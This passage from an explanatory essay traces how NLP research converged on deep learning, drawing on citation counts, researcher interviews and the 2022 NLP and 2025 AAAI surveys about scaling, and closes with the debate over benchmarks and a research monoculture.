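Several interviewees felt that the latest cycle had concentrated the field more than earlier ones. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the main archive of NLP research cited the paper that introduced BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. No other paper came close to that share in any year. The share suggests how many researchers had to take BERT into account, though a citation does not prove that they used it.

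Shared software was part of the reason. Researchers used to write their own programs, and one recalled spending about 90% of the time rebuilding other people's methods. Free toolkits such as PyTorch and ready-made models from the company Hugging Face cut a new student's preparation from six months to a few weeks. Gururaja and colleagues call the result a "software lottery", after Hooker's "hardware lottery". A method that the toolkits support takes little work to try, while anyone with a different idea has to build everything alone and still compete on the same benchmarks.

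The availability of software tools convincingly explains why the shift sped up, and this explanation doesn't depend on tacit knowledge or missing theories. It poorly explains how the shift began, because people built the tools in response to the method's popularity. Google released its toolkit TensorFlow in 2015, three years after AlexNet, and the PyTorch paper appeared in 2019.

Researchers disagreed most sharply about benchmarks. Some senior researchers missed the "patient money" that DARPA once gave without asking for results, when a demonstration succeeded if it did something no machine had done before. They complained that the later demand for scores had cut off funding for ideas that did not work immediately, including neural networks, which stayed out of favour until 2011. Others welcomed the change. One said that comparing results had brought people together to exchange ideas, and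 another said that it had helped the field drop elegant techniques that did not work well.

Both groups may be describing the same events accurately. When funding depends on immediate results, some projects that deserved to end will lose it, and so will some that needed another ten years. Researchers probably remember one kind or the other depending on whether the projects were their own.

The interviewees also disagreed about dates. Many placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and one credited Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. Others named Wayne and Sears, who started the speech contests in the 1980s. People tend to date a change from when it reached their own work, and speech recognition adopted benchmarks before most research on text did.

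Memory is unreliable about figures too. Less than six years after the 2012 conference where the Toronto team presented AlexNet, a French vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the error rates had been 17% for Toronto and 27.03% for the best competitor. The official figures were 15.3% and 26.2%, so the researcher was roughly right only about the gap.

The same account is more useful on motives. The researcher said that the result had ruined ten years of careful tuning by people who wanted to understand why each feature was there. In the discussion, Fei-Fei Li asked LeCun whether the network was fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun was delighted to answer that it was exactly the same. If the account is right, vision researchers reluctantly gave up features they understood because the network scored better.

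Interviews also miss people who left the field. Gururaja and colleagues spoke only to researchers with at least three publications in the field, most of them at Western institutions. One of the 26 interviewees mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who had quit NLP because they felt alienated by the field's focus on machine learning. Those colleagues might have disagreed about whether their knowledge had stopped being useful or had just become impossible to publish.

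### What researchers expected from scaling

Surveys reach more people than interviews and put the same questions to all of them. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They analysed answers from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that criterion. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed how many others would.

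The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a general society for AI researchers, received 475 responses to a survey for its report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) gives the answers on reasoning and evaluation. Landymore, in *Tip the Scales*, reports the same survey's result on scaling, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches or surpasses people in every area.

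| Survey | Respondents | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP, 2022 | 327 | Will scaling up existing techniques be enough to solve any important problem in NLP? | 17% agreed |
| NLP, 2022 | 327 | Will some important problems require explicit language structure based on linguistic theory? | 50% agreed |
| NLP, 2022 | 327 | Will some important problems require strong inductive biases designed by experts? | 51% agreed |
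| NLP, 2022 | 327 | Will at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 draw clearly on recent linguistics or cognitive science? | 61% thought it likely |
| AAAI, 2025 | Up to 475 | Will scaling up current AI approaches lead to AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AAAI, 2025 | About 260 | What is the smallest share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning requires? | 61.8% said half or more |

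The NLP statement on scaling was very strong: given the data and compute that might exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough for "any important real-world problem or application". Even someone who expected scaling to solve nine out of ten problems should have disagreed. But respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest misjudgement in the survey. More than 72% also thought the field was focusing too much on scale.

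Neither group was a random sample. In the NLP survey, 58% of respondents came from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. About three quarters were academics, who could rarely afford to train the largest models. Academics were also more likely to agree that private firms had too much influence, at 82% compared with 58% of people in industry. In the AAAI survey, only about 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, and most of them worked on the subject, so supporters of symbolic methods may be overrepresented.

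Even with these biases, the NLP survey helps explain why researchers adopted learned systems. By 2022 pretrained models dominated the field, but few of the people using them believed that scale would be enough, and about half expected a return to linguistic structure. So most of them cannot have adopted learned systems because "The Bitter Lesson" convinced them. Better scores, convenient software and the need to publish would all lead people to use a method even if they expected to reach its limits.

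The surveys' forecasts have a mixed record. ChatGPT appeared five months after the NLP survey closed, and language models have since taken over many tasks without any grammar written into them. The expected return to linguistics has not happened so far, although the question about the most-cited systems cannot be settled until 2030. That answer surprised Michael and colleagues at the time because the leading systems of 2022 already borrowed very little from linguistics. However, the large majority who doubted that existing techniques would be enough can point to the gains from reinforcement learning since 2024, which required new methods as well as more computing. Those new methods were also forms of learning.

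The AAAI respondents' estimate about reasoning looks worse. Nineteen months after their report appeared in March 2025, OpenAI released its AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A learned system found the proof, although symbolic software can check it. At least in mathematics, a system did not have to be half symbolic to reason well beyond the ordinary human level.

Their answer on AGI is harder to judge. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the report described in the systems of the time, including poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning. If a laboratory fixes these with a new kind of training on a larger scale, both sides could claim to have been right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably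 the central disagreement" in the subject. Some sceptics it describes go further and think current systems may be unable even to invent the designs that would replace them.

Individual forecasts of a change of method have done no better. Hao's article ended by suggesting that the era of deep learning might soon be over, but the most capable systems at the end of 2026 are still deep networks. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had told her that a different technique had dominated every decade, so the 2020s should be no exception. Six decades are a small sample, however, and no earlier method had attracted as much money, specialised hardware and trained staff.

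François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Koch and Peterson that models had become perhaps twice as good while training costs rose a hundredfold, and that the field would eventually have to explore new directions. He was partly right, since laboratories turned to new kinds of training. But they kept the same kind of network, and capabilities grew faster after 2024 than before.

### Progress or monoculture

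Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, a farming term for growing a single crop, which can be very productive but means giving up the alternatives. They acknowledge that the method produced extraordinary progress, but object that it has made AI harder to explain, more energy-intensive and dependent on a few companies.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), Hardt discusses the complaints that benchmarks narrow research and encourage people to game the score. He accepts most of the criticisms, including the ethical ones and the charge that benchmarks favour large technology companies. He also finds the scientific case for benchmarks much less clear than the case against them, but he considers it undeniable that they have driven progress.

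Benchmark results have mostly held up where researchers have checked them against other evidence. When Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new photographs collected to match ImageNet, the systems ranked in nearly the same order as on the original test set. Human raters mostly confirmed the automatic scores of Google's translation systems.

Newer benchmarks deserve less trust. Gururaja's interviewees remembered researchers making gradual progress on labelling parts of speech for about twenty years, whereas models now master some benchmarks within months. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) examined the benchmarks that AI developers highlight when they release models. Many are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science and mathematics, with little attention to whether they measure what their names suggest. The study concludes that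 developers use them more for marketing than for measurement. In the AAAI survey, 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research, and 8% disagreed.

A benchmark can track real progress and still narrow the range of methods researchers pursue, so evidence for one claim does not refute the other. Klinger and colleagues explain how narrowing could happen even if every researcher acts sensibly. Researchers who work on the leading method benefit from it soon. Work on alternatives benefits everyone, but only if the leading method eventually runs into problems, so too few people do it. Economists similarly argue that the QWERTY keyboard stayed in use because everyone had already learned it.

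It remains unclear whether AI lost anything by concentrating on one method. Klinger and colleagues studied whether a powerful method had gained momentum and whether variety had declined as a result, but they left open whether anyone would come to regret it. Measuring any loss would require knowing what AI would look like if funders had spread their money more evenly. No rival as good as deep learning has appeared, but that is weak evidence that none was possible, since few people with large budgets have looked for one.

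The history of neural networks is probably the best argument for supporting unfashionable methods. Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher who works on a different approach, is encouraged by the example of backpropagation, which was attractive mathematics for decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. He thinks his own work might need another couple of decades. In 2005, a funder who looked only at benchmark scores would have had little reason to support the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, whose methods came to dominate the field after 2012.
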